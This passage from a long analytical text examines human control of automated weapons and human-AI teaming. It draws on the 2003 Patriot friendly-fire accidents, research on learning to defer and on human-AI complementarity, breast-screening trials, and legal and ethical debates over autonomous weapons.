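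The first was the loss of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

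The software had applied its rules correctly. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and the Tornado's path met them as it began to descend. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate, and could not answer the encrypted signal. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.

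The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The British inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have changed the label as the aircraft changed course. But they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting would have been very dangerous if the missile had been real.

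American investigators placed more emphasis on the aircraft's role. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news report, US Central Command said that the identification failure caused the Patriot system to misidentify the Tornado. Both inquiries found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. On the British account, the crew accepted a wrong label and fired, whereas in Sharkey's example the crew would have failed to veto an automatic launch.

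The second accident grew partly out of an attempt to prevent a repeat of the first. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for over 35 years and led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the accidents, explains the connection in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Commanders wanted a second look before a battery fired, so they had crews put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

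Early in April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile, found an American F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot. The officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

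So nobody decided to shoot at that aircraft, and the officer did not realise there was a launch to veto. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The false track had a technical cause. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, whereas Hawley counts two in 11. The third appears to be the one in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Adding the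 two aircraft gives Hawley's 11. Neither count gives the crews' error rate, because both leave out the friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked but did not fire at.

### How the crews came to trust the system

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects would have been there, and in a nuclear war the risk of a mistaken launch might have seemed acceptable. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

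That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not handle such engagements quickly enough. Hawley says there were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about human supervision of automated air defence. A technical specialist on the Army's later investigation told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

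After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Any launch needed specific permission from the Air Force, which could take too long to get against a ballistic missile. The Patriot batteries launched no more missiles in that war, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The Army also added checks on decisions to fire, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught crews to question its labels. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, similar mistakes still occurred when events departed from the script.

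Hawley concludes that a requirement for "positive human control" may amount to little more than having a "warm body" at the controls. He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is no longer sure how much training would be enough.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the system. Engineers settled the design early and left most testing by users until the end, when changes were expensive. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training. On this view, even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot's label.

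The British findings support much of this. Narrower criteria or a working set of codes might have saved the Tornado even with the same crew at the screen. The findings also suggest that a crew with a proper link to headquarters could have done better. SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon advisory panel thought the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. That would have helped only if the operators had also had evidence besides the symbol on the screen.

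### Dekker and Woods on substitution

The Patriot accidents illustrate a broader argument by Dekker and Woods in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (2002) that a designer cannot simply swap a machine for a person at one task and expect the rest of the work to stay the same. Automation "transforms human practice" and makes people adapt their skills and routines. Dekker later wrote that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than replacing a human weakness. With the launchers on standby, for instance, the director had to remember that an order to get ready would have the effect of an order to fire, which officers did not have to consider when their battery fired only on command.

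People who work with machines can develop new strengths that no designer planned. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring heart patients. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to work out an elaborate way of connecting, labelling and arranging the displays before every operation. They did this so regularly that they called the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that many systems work only because people adapt in this way, although designers often treat variation in human work as a fault.

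The claim about substitution is more convincing for some functions than for others. A crew that identifies aircraft also learns who is flying where, and loses some of that knowledge when software takes over. Calculating launch times by hand teaches a crew much less that it will need later, so automating the calculation probably does little harm. Before automating a function, designers could ask what people learn by doing it and find another way to give them that knowledge.

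Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask about humans and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" instead of asking who does what. De Winter and Dodou objected that engineers must still decide what to automate. They cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that people who give up on function allocation cannot expect designers to take them seriously, and Sheridan's complaint that nobody had yet explained human–machine cooperation in useful terms. For example, a contractor building a launcher has to decide whether it fires by itself or waits for approval, and advice to make the crew and the software get along does not settle that choice.

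### Interdependence analysis of one step

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues offered a more practical method for teams of people and robots. In their interdependence analysis, designers still ask who does what, but also who could help. They break a step into smaller parts and rate whether each team member could do each part reliably alone, do it alone but unreliably, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. They then identify who could support the performer, and whether that support is essential or would just make the work more reliable or efficient.

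The table applies a simplified version to the identification of the Tornado, with ratings based on the British findings.

| Part of identification | Who can perform it | Who can support, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring speed, height and course | Software, reliably | The crew can add little |
| Matching the path to a type of missile | Software, unreliably | Planners or crew who know which missiles Iraq has can narrow the criteria |
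| Checking for a friendly signal | Software, if it has the codes and the aircraft's equipment works | The crew can check the codes, and headquarters can supply missing ones |
| Comparing the track with expected flights | Headquarters, or a crew with the flight plans | Software can display planned routes beside the track |
| Settling the label | The crew, unreliably on the symbol alone | Software can show how well the path still fits, and headquarters can report friendly aircraft |

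Designers who allocated tasks by comparing abilities might have stopped at the second row and given the matching to the software, because no person could do it as quickly. The analysis would have led designers to ask why the software was unreliable at matching and who had the missing knowledge.

The designers then have to make the support possible. For this, Johnson and colleagues require that team members be able to observe, predict and direct one another. In the Tornado case, the crew needed to see which criteria the track had met and how narrowly, and to know that the battery lacked a set of codes and that a silent aircraft might have broken equipment. The software needed the flight plans and any sightings by the crew in a form it could use.

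In the F/A-18 case, the main problem was prediction. The director needed to know what the system would do once a launcher was ready, and a warning such as "a ready launcher will fire at this track" might have been enough. In the Tornado case, the crew needed a forecast of when the label might change and how long they could safely wait. A designer would also have to predict the crew's behavior, for example by testing how many people notice a warning within ten seconds.

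To direct the system, the crew needed a way to mark a track as doubtful and hold fire on it without switching off their defence against everything else. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode was that it was nearly all or nothing, with few points where operators could influence a decision. Software can also direct the crew, for example by requiring them to check a particular route before it accepts a launch order.

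The method still relies on estimates of ability, and a designer who overrates the crew will get a bad result. It also does not determine who should have authority over the launch, because the person best able to judge whether a label is correct may not be the one entitled to act on it. But the method makes it harder to count a person as a safeguard without checking what that person can see and do in the time available. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, probably too little for relayed radio calls. Most of the useful help would have had to come earlier, when someone could still load the missing codes, narrow the criteria and tell the battery which way the Tornados would return.

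## Whether people and machines do better together

An army usually pairs a person with a machine in the hope that the two will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. The pair achieve complementarity if they do better together than the better of the two would alone. If a crew identify 80% of aircraft correctly without software and 88% with it, the software has helped them. But if the software would have got 90% right without the crew, the pair fall short of complementarity, and an army that cared only about accuracy should have left the crew out.

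A person and a machine can do better together than either does alone only if they make mistakes on different cases, because otherwise neither can correct the other. They also need a way to tell which of them to trust in each case, such as the person's own doubts, a fixed rule or another program.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine labels 90% of aircraft correctly as friendly or hostile, and a person labels 80% correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get the other 98% right. But if the person is right only about aircraft that the machine also gets right, even someone who always knew which to believe would get only 90% right.

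No real selector always picks the right answer. If their mistakes are independent, the person and the machine are both right in 72% of cases, only the machine is right in 18%, and only the person is right in 8%. They therefore disagree on 26% of the aircraft. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give the right answer 85% of the time overall, which is worse than the machine alone. To beat the machine, the selector must settle more than 18 ÷ 26, or about 69%, of the disagreements correctly.

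Another method is to divide the cases before anyone answers. Suppose software can pick out the hardest tenth of the aircraft, where the machine is right 50% of the time and the person 70%. The machine must be right about 94% of the time on the rest to average 90%. If the person takes the hard cases and the machine takes the others, the team gets:

0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 92%

The person does worse on the hard cases than on aircraft in general, but the machine's accuracy drops much further, so these are still the right cases to give to the person. A designer who compared only the overall scores would have given every aircraft to the machine. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, and the best split could change if firing at a friendly aircraft does more harm than missing a hostile one.

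The tests with distorted pictures suggest that people and vision models often meet the first condition, since each gets many pictures right that the other gets wrong. The second condition seems harder to meet.

### Learning to defer

Software can divide the cases through learning to defer, a method that David Madras and colleagues named in 2018. The model trains on past cases, the correct answers and the answers that people gave. It learns how to label a case and when to pass it to a person instead. For a new aircraft, it has to decide whether to do so before the person has looked.

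Training tries to minimise the average of the following loss over all the cases:

(1 − d) × machine's error + d × (person's error + c)

Here d is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it answers. Each error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and c is the cost of the person's time. Because d can only be 0 or 1, developers usually train with a smoother approximation.

The loss is lowest if the model hands a case to the person whenever the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than c. In the example, the gap on the hard cases is 20 percentage points, so the model should hand them over if c is 0.05 and keep them if c is 0.25.

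This differs from handing over every case where the machine has low confidence. A blurred picture may be hard for the machine but even harder for the person, so handing it over would make the result worse. Training both parts together also lets the model specialise. If a person will label all the aircraft photographed in snow, the model can give up accuracy on those photographs to become more accurate on the rest.

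The method can fail if the people change. The training data come from particular people at a particular time, and a new crew may be less experienced or more tired. Suppose the person's accuracy on the hard tenth falls from 70% to 40%. The team then gets 89% of all cases right, slightly less than the machine alone, but the software keeps handing the person the same cases. Even if the crew stay the same, a busy night could bring more hard cases than they have time for.

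This approach can also fail if the cases change. The model refers to people the cases that resemble those it got wrong in training, so an unfamiliar drone that resembles an easy case may never reach a person. An enemy would look for such cases. One precaution is to send people a random sample of the cases the model would have kept. This takes some of their time, but it can reveal new mistakes and keeps them in practice on ordinary aircraft.

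### Delegates and what a person can distinguish

In other arrangements, the person chooses when to hand a case to the machine, which then acts without review. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to design a machine for this role. In its mathematical model, the person and the machine each see only some features of a case. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and the person must hand over either all the cases in a category or none of them. The machine has its own categories, based on the features it sees.

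An invented example shows why this matters. Half of the aircraft appear near the coast and half over the open sea. A designer can offer an officer one of two programs for labeling them. The table gives the percentage of aircraft that each labels correctly.

| | Officer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the coast | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| Over the open sea | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Overall | 80% | 85% | 77.5% |

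Program A is better on its own, but the team gets 92.5% right with program B and only 87.5% with program A, because the officer will keep the coastal aircraft in either case and hand over only those at sea. A designer may be unable to combine the strengths of both programs, because the software may lack the information the officer uses to tell where the coast is.

Suppose the officer can't tell the two groups apart either. The officer can then compare only the overall scores, and so would hand everything to program A (85%) but nothing to program B (80%). Program A is now the better choice, although neither program has changed.

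Greenwood and colleagues prove that the program that performs best alone can be an arbitrarily worse teammate than the best delegate. They show that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general, but they give efficient methods for several kinds of problem. In simulations, a designer repeatedly improved the program for the categories in which people used it. This did not always lead to the best delegate but often came close.

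In the model, the person knows how well the machine performs in each category, but a new crew would not. Mistakes about handing over also do more harm when the program is specialised. If someone leaves program B switched on as the ship approaches the coast, it will mislabel 40% of the aircraft there.

### Narrowing a person's options

A machine can also remove the options it rates as poor and leave the choice among the rest to a person. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with a game about fighting a wildfire, in which players repeatedly choose which burning square to deal with. An AI agent gives every available action a score, which the system rescales so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0. Apart from a small random adjustment, the player may choose any action whose score satisfies:

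score ≥ 1 − ε

If four burning squares score 1, 0.93, 0.7 and 0, the player can choose between the first two when ε is 0.1. The player can choose any square when ε is 1 and only the top one when it is 0. The researchers developed an algorithm that tries different values of ε over many games and concentrates on those with the best results.

In a study with 1,600 participants and 16,000 games, some people played with a system that did not let them choose the options it rated lowest, so they did not need to judge when to trust the AI agent. They scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and more than 2% higher than the agent. This is complementarity, where people and machines do better together than either does alone, and it occurred even though the agent was much better than unaided people.

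This restriction can also rule out the best action. If the agent wrongly gives that action a low score, the person can't choose it, however obvious it looks. Finding a good value of ε took many repetitions of the same game. A navy could do this in a simulator but hardly in a war. The player makes every choice, but whoever sets ε determines how many actions the player can choose from. The arrangement resembles level 3 on the scale of automation, where the computer narrows the options to a few.

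### What the experiments show on average

The wildfire result is unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (team's average score − comparison score) ÷ standard deviation

On average, human-machine teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.23). The software usually helped people, but giving the task to the stronger partner alone would have produced higher scores on average.

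The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Teams beat both partners when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same setup for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

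If the mistakes were independent, perfect selection would have given about 88% accuracy for the reviews and 95% for the birds. The bird teams came fairly close, while the review teams did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, and it implies that a person added as a check on a machine that performs better may overrule it in the wrong cases.

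In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The averages therefore provide little evidence about learning to defer or narrowing options. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Teams also did relatively better at creating things such as text and images than at choosing between fixed options. Deciding whether an aircraft is friendly is a choice between fixed options.

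In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, using almost entirely different experiments.

| Comparison | Earlier AI (2024 analysis) | Generative AI (2026 analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

More capable AI has therefore not brought complementarity on average. For generative AI, the second row is less certain than the first because few results include a score for the AI alone. The new analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 results, from 54 experiments, have that score. Without it, nobody can tell whether the person improved on the machine. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

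In the new analysis, dividing the work between person and machine was associated with better results, including when compared with whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways, and because the analysis tested many such associations without correcting for the number of tests.

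AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to copying out the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company checked 30 papers and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are encouraging but small. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average can predict how a particular crew would do with particular software.

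### Whether people had a chance to learn

The experiments may have given people too little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis for such opportunities. In a typical study, participants did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

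Teams did somewhat better with feedback, most clearly when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its uncertainty range included zero. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so people may need to see some explanations turn out to be wrong before they can use them well.

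Berger and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. None of the experiments varied the feedback, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Still, the objection is fair, since soldiers may use the same software for months.

Months of use help only if soldiers find out when they were wrong. Crews can practise on recorded tracks whose identity is known and find out immediately whether they were right. After a real strike, the answer may come late or remain in dispute, as with the men killed at Barisha. If crews count every unquestioned strike as correct, they may learn to trust software that is often wrong.

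### Radiologists with and without AI

Medicine offers some of the best evidence about experts, because doctors can often find out later who was right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied the information professional radiologists had for the same kind of diagnostic task. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

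The radiologists made the mistakes of giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of what they could see for themselves. To see why the second is a mistake, suppose the odds that a patient has a disease start at 1 to 1. A radiologist notices a shadow on the image that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The software responds to the same shadow and also gives 4 to 1. If these were independent pieces of evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. But both come from one shadow, so the chance should stay close to 80%.

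A missile crew could wrongly treat agreement between an officer and a program as confirmation that an aircraft is hostile. If both relied on the aircraft's failure to answer the identification signal, their agreement would add almost no evidence, because a broken transmitter on the aircraft would mislead both.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best design gives cases to a person alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. They report the same main findings in an August 2026 revision. These findings support dividing the cases, although contextual information remains a good reason to give some of them to people.

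### Breast-screening trials

The MASAI trial tested such a division on a large scale in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this method or to standard reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled round. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detects, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

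| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, adds that the method reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Its headline, "fewer missed cancer cases", slightly overstates the evidence. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial does make it unlikely that AI increases interval cancers by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The gain in sensitivity is better supported.

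This is strong evidence that software can help radiologists find more cancers with less work. It isn't evidence of complementarity in the strict sense, because no group of women had their mammograms read by software alone. Sending women home based only on the software's reading would have been hard to justify ethically in a first trial.

In a later Spanish trial, software declared low-risk mammograms normal without any radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to an abstract on the French website cancer.fr, the researchers applied both this method and standard reading to the mammograms of 31,301 women, and the new method reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the new method detected about 15% more cancers, but nearly 15% more women were called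 back for further tests. Whether the extra detections justify the extra recalls depends on how much harm an unnecessary recall does compared with a missed cancer.

The two trials divide authority differently. In MASAI, a radiologist could still find a cancer in a mammogram with a low score. In the Spanish method, the software decided about two-thirds of the cases alone, and radiologists never saw those mammograms and so could not correct its mistakes.

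Hospitals can also keep the radiologists' judgements separate from the software's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This method did better than conventional reading. It takes more of the radiologists' time than MASAI's method, but it protects their first reading from automation bias.

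A software update can also change which cases a rule assigns to humans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one program on mammograms from Norway. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. A clinic that installed the update and kept the rule "two readers for a score of 10" would therefore send a different set of women to a second radiologist. The change looks helpful, but the clinic would need to check how many healthy women also moved into the top group.

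Screening is an easier setting than war in several ways. The pictures come from similar machines, radiologists have time to look, and follow-up shows most mistakes within about two years. Screening also has no enemy who studies the software to find out what it misses.

### A test of the Fitts list with a robot arm

Mol and colleagues tested the Fitts list directly in a physical task. Twenty-six people used a tool on a robot arm to grind away simulated damage on a screen. The person or the robot could position the tool, and either could press it down. Each participant tried all four ways of dividing these two functions and was told to work quickly without grinding undamaged areas.

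According to the 1951 list, machines are better at applying force smoothly and precisely, which suggests that people should position the tool while the robot presses. When they worked this way, people ground less of the undamaged surface, felt less frustrated and found the work less physically demanding than when they pressed and the robot positioned the tool. The work took about as long either way.

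But the division the list favored did not produce better work than a person doing both jobs by hand. The work was fastest, and caused the least damage on average, when the robot did both jobs and a person watched, ready to press a button when it strayed. The researchers had tuned the robot to work near the limit of human performance and had programmed its mistakes, so this does not show that robots are generally better at grinding. Still, the list identified only the better of two ways to share the task, and did not show that sharing it would improve the result.

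Participants rated the arrangement that follows the list as the most useful and satisfying, and they felt least useful and engaged when they only supervised. Giving up control of position reduced their sense of autonomy much more than giving up control of force, perhaps because position determines where the work happens. A factory might reasonably choose the shared arrangement to spare its workers' joints and keep their interest, even if it is no faster. The test was short and the task was artificial, so longer use in a real workshop could change these preferences. The sample was also mostly male, with 22 men among the 26 participants.

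### Air Force planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software on military planning in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Participants received simulated battle problems and proposed courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a target.

In September 2025, a general involved in the work said that software produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but he said that not all of the software's plans were workable. A plan can look complete and still fail if, for example, it relies on a sensor that can't see through cloud.

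The Air Force later announced much better results. It said 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans made by people, which took about 19 minutes.

These figures come from public statements, not a full scientific report, and the 97% is for the best program tested. The scoring measures whether a plan could work, not whether it is the best plan or whether its aim justifies the risk to civilians. The figures also compare the software with people working without it. To test whether people and software do better together, the Air Force would need to score the plans that people chose or changed with the software's help against the software's own first choice.

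High accuracy does not remove the need for such a test. If each plan has a 97% chance of being workable and the failures are independent, a set of ten contains at least one unworkable plan about 26% of the time. Officers whose own plans are valid only half the time might not notice the bad one. But checking a plan can be easier than writing one, especially for an officer who has information the software lacks, such as that a tanker aircraft has just turned back.

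### Human-computer chess teams

Chess players have teamed up with computers for longer than almost anyone else. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. Because both players could check their calculations with a computer, Kasparov's advantage in calculating mattered much less.

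The best-known success for teams of people and computers came in 2005, in an online "freestyle" chess tournament that allowed any combination of the two. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, though several grandmasters had entered with computers of their own. Kasparov credited the amateurs' process for using the computers, and argued that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player using a computer with a worse process.

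Both conditions for complementarity held at the time. Chess programs calculated very well but misjudged some long-term plans, and different programs made different mistakes. The two amateurs had practised comparing the programs and learned which to trust in each kind of position.

The programs have since improved so much that a human teammate now adds little. In a game at normal speed, a person who overrules a leading program will nearly always choose a worse move. People may still contribute something in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and can use computers. But nearly all games at its highest level now end in draws, so it is hard to tell how much the person contributes.

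Chess shows that the advantage of combining people and machines can be temporary, so an army whose mixed teams do better than its software should keep testing the software alone. People won't necessarily lose their value in war at the same rate as in chess, which has fixed rules, a clear goal and no hidden pieces, and which programs can practise by playing millions of games. The Go programs that lost to a trick amateurs could understand show that, even in a board game, human judgement can become useful again when an opponent looks for unusual positions.

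## Reasons for human authority that do not depend on skill

Suppose a navy tests its software against its best crews, mixed teams and people trying to deceive the software, and the software alone always makes the fewest mistakes. Comparison allocation would then give the software the decision to fire. Many people would still object, for at least four reasons: someone must be answerable for an attack, people should not die by a machine's decision, the law is written for human decision-makers, and a person can catch failures that nobody foresaw. The first three reasons could hold despite the test results. The fourth still depends on skill, because a person can be good or bad at catching failures.

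### Someone to answer for the attack

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned that the weapon might act unexpectedly, or the commander if nobody could have predicted the attack. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to fight with a weapon that leaves nobody to hold responsible.

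States use a similar argument in Geneva, where they have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the United Nations, records Panama's delegate arguing that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon breaks the law. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have "meaningful human control", which means informed and effective control over attacks.

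Commanders already answer for weapons they do not steer. A homing missile steers itself after launch, but a commander who fires one at a busy harbour is still responsible if it hits a ferry. A commander can also be responsible for a soldier's crime, even though the soldier chose to commit it, if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. An army could likewise hold an officer responsible for releasing an autonomous weapon where it was likely to kill civilians.

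This reply works when the officer could foresee the danger, but it is weaker when no test had revealed the mistake. Conventional missiles can also fail in ways nobody could foresee, though, and people usually call those failures accidents. The state can still owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. So the responsibility argument supports giving someone the knowledge and power to decide where, when and for how long to use the weapon, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every target. Better software would cause fewer wrongful deaths, but the remaining mistakes might be the strangest ones, which are the hardest to blame on anyone fairly.

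Adding a person to approve each attack can also make responsibility less fair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the system and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, for example, an Army board wanted to reprimand an officer who had not realised that his order would launch a missile.

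A person who has ten seconds to approve a machine's decision, and knows only the label the software assigned, can easily be named in a report as responsible but has little control over the decision. If armies involve people so that someone is responsible, they need to give those people enough information to disagree and enough time to act, and must not punish them for refusing. Otherwise it would be fairer to hold the commander who chose the arrangement responsible.

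### Death by a machine's decision

Some people would object to machines killing people even if responsibility were clear. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death because they have neither morality nor mortality. On this view, someone who kills a person should at least be able to understand what a death is and to decide against it. A machine that matches a man to a target profile treats him as a set of measurements, and this violates his dignity even if he is a lawful target and the machine has identified him correctly.

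*U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (WGCU, 2026) describes a swarm of drones that could in theory kill everyone wearing a red sweater. Most of the horror comes from the person who chose that target profile. With a lawful profile, such as soldiers firing from a trench, it is harder to say what the machine adds to the horror. An artillery crew may shell the same trench from 30 kilometres away without knowing anything about the men in it, and landmines also kill without anyone considering the victims.

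A defender could answer that the artillery crew can still refuse to fire, and that this chance of mercy matters. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves described seeing a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. Human soldiers offer their enemies a chance of mercy, but it may be small and it depends on the individual soldier.

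The hardest objection to the dignity argument is that banning the machines could increase civilian deaths. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and machines would kill eight, two more civilians would die under a ban, and Heller would reject the ban for that reason. Supporters of the dignity argument can reply that some ways of killing are wrong even when they save lives overall, as many people believe about torture. This position is coherent, but its supporters have to accept the two deaths, and they should say whether they would still hold it if the difference were two hundred.

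The argument also implies different rules for different targets. It doesn't apply to a gun that shoots down an incoming missile, and it applies less clearly to a weapon that recognises tanks, since the machine selects a vehicle and not a person, although the crew still die. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. It proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A warship stays a military target, but a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

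Yet the ICRC supports this ban mostly with reasons other than dignity. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would pose no risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It expects the weapons to spread to police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals. Weapons that were better at recognizing people who must not be attacked would weaken the first reason, but they would not prevent misuse and might be more attractive to those the ICRC fears would misuse them.

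### Duties that the law places on people

Under the law of war, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on people. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate said that this article requires judgements about the expected effects and the military advantage, which armed forces then carry out through measures of control. If a machine made these judgements, they would not have been made by anyone with a legal duty to make them.

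The drafters of 1977 may have written about people only because nobody else could plan an attack. States could change the law, so its wording alone cannot show that they shouldn't. A more immediate problem is that the law specifies who must judge an attack but not when. An officer who switches on a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea can probably foresee its effects. An officer who releases one over a town for a week has also made a decision, but can hardly foresee what will be in front of the weapon days later.

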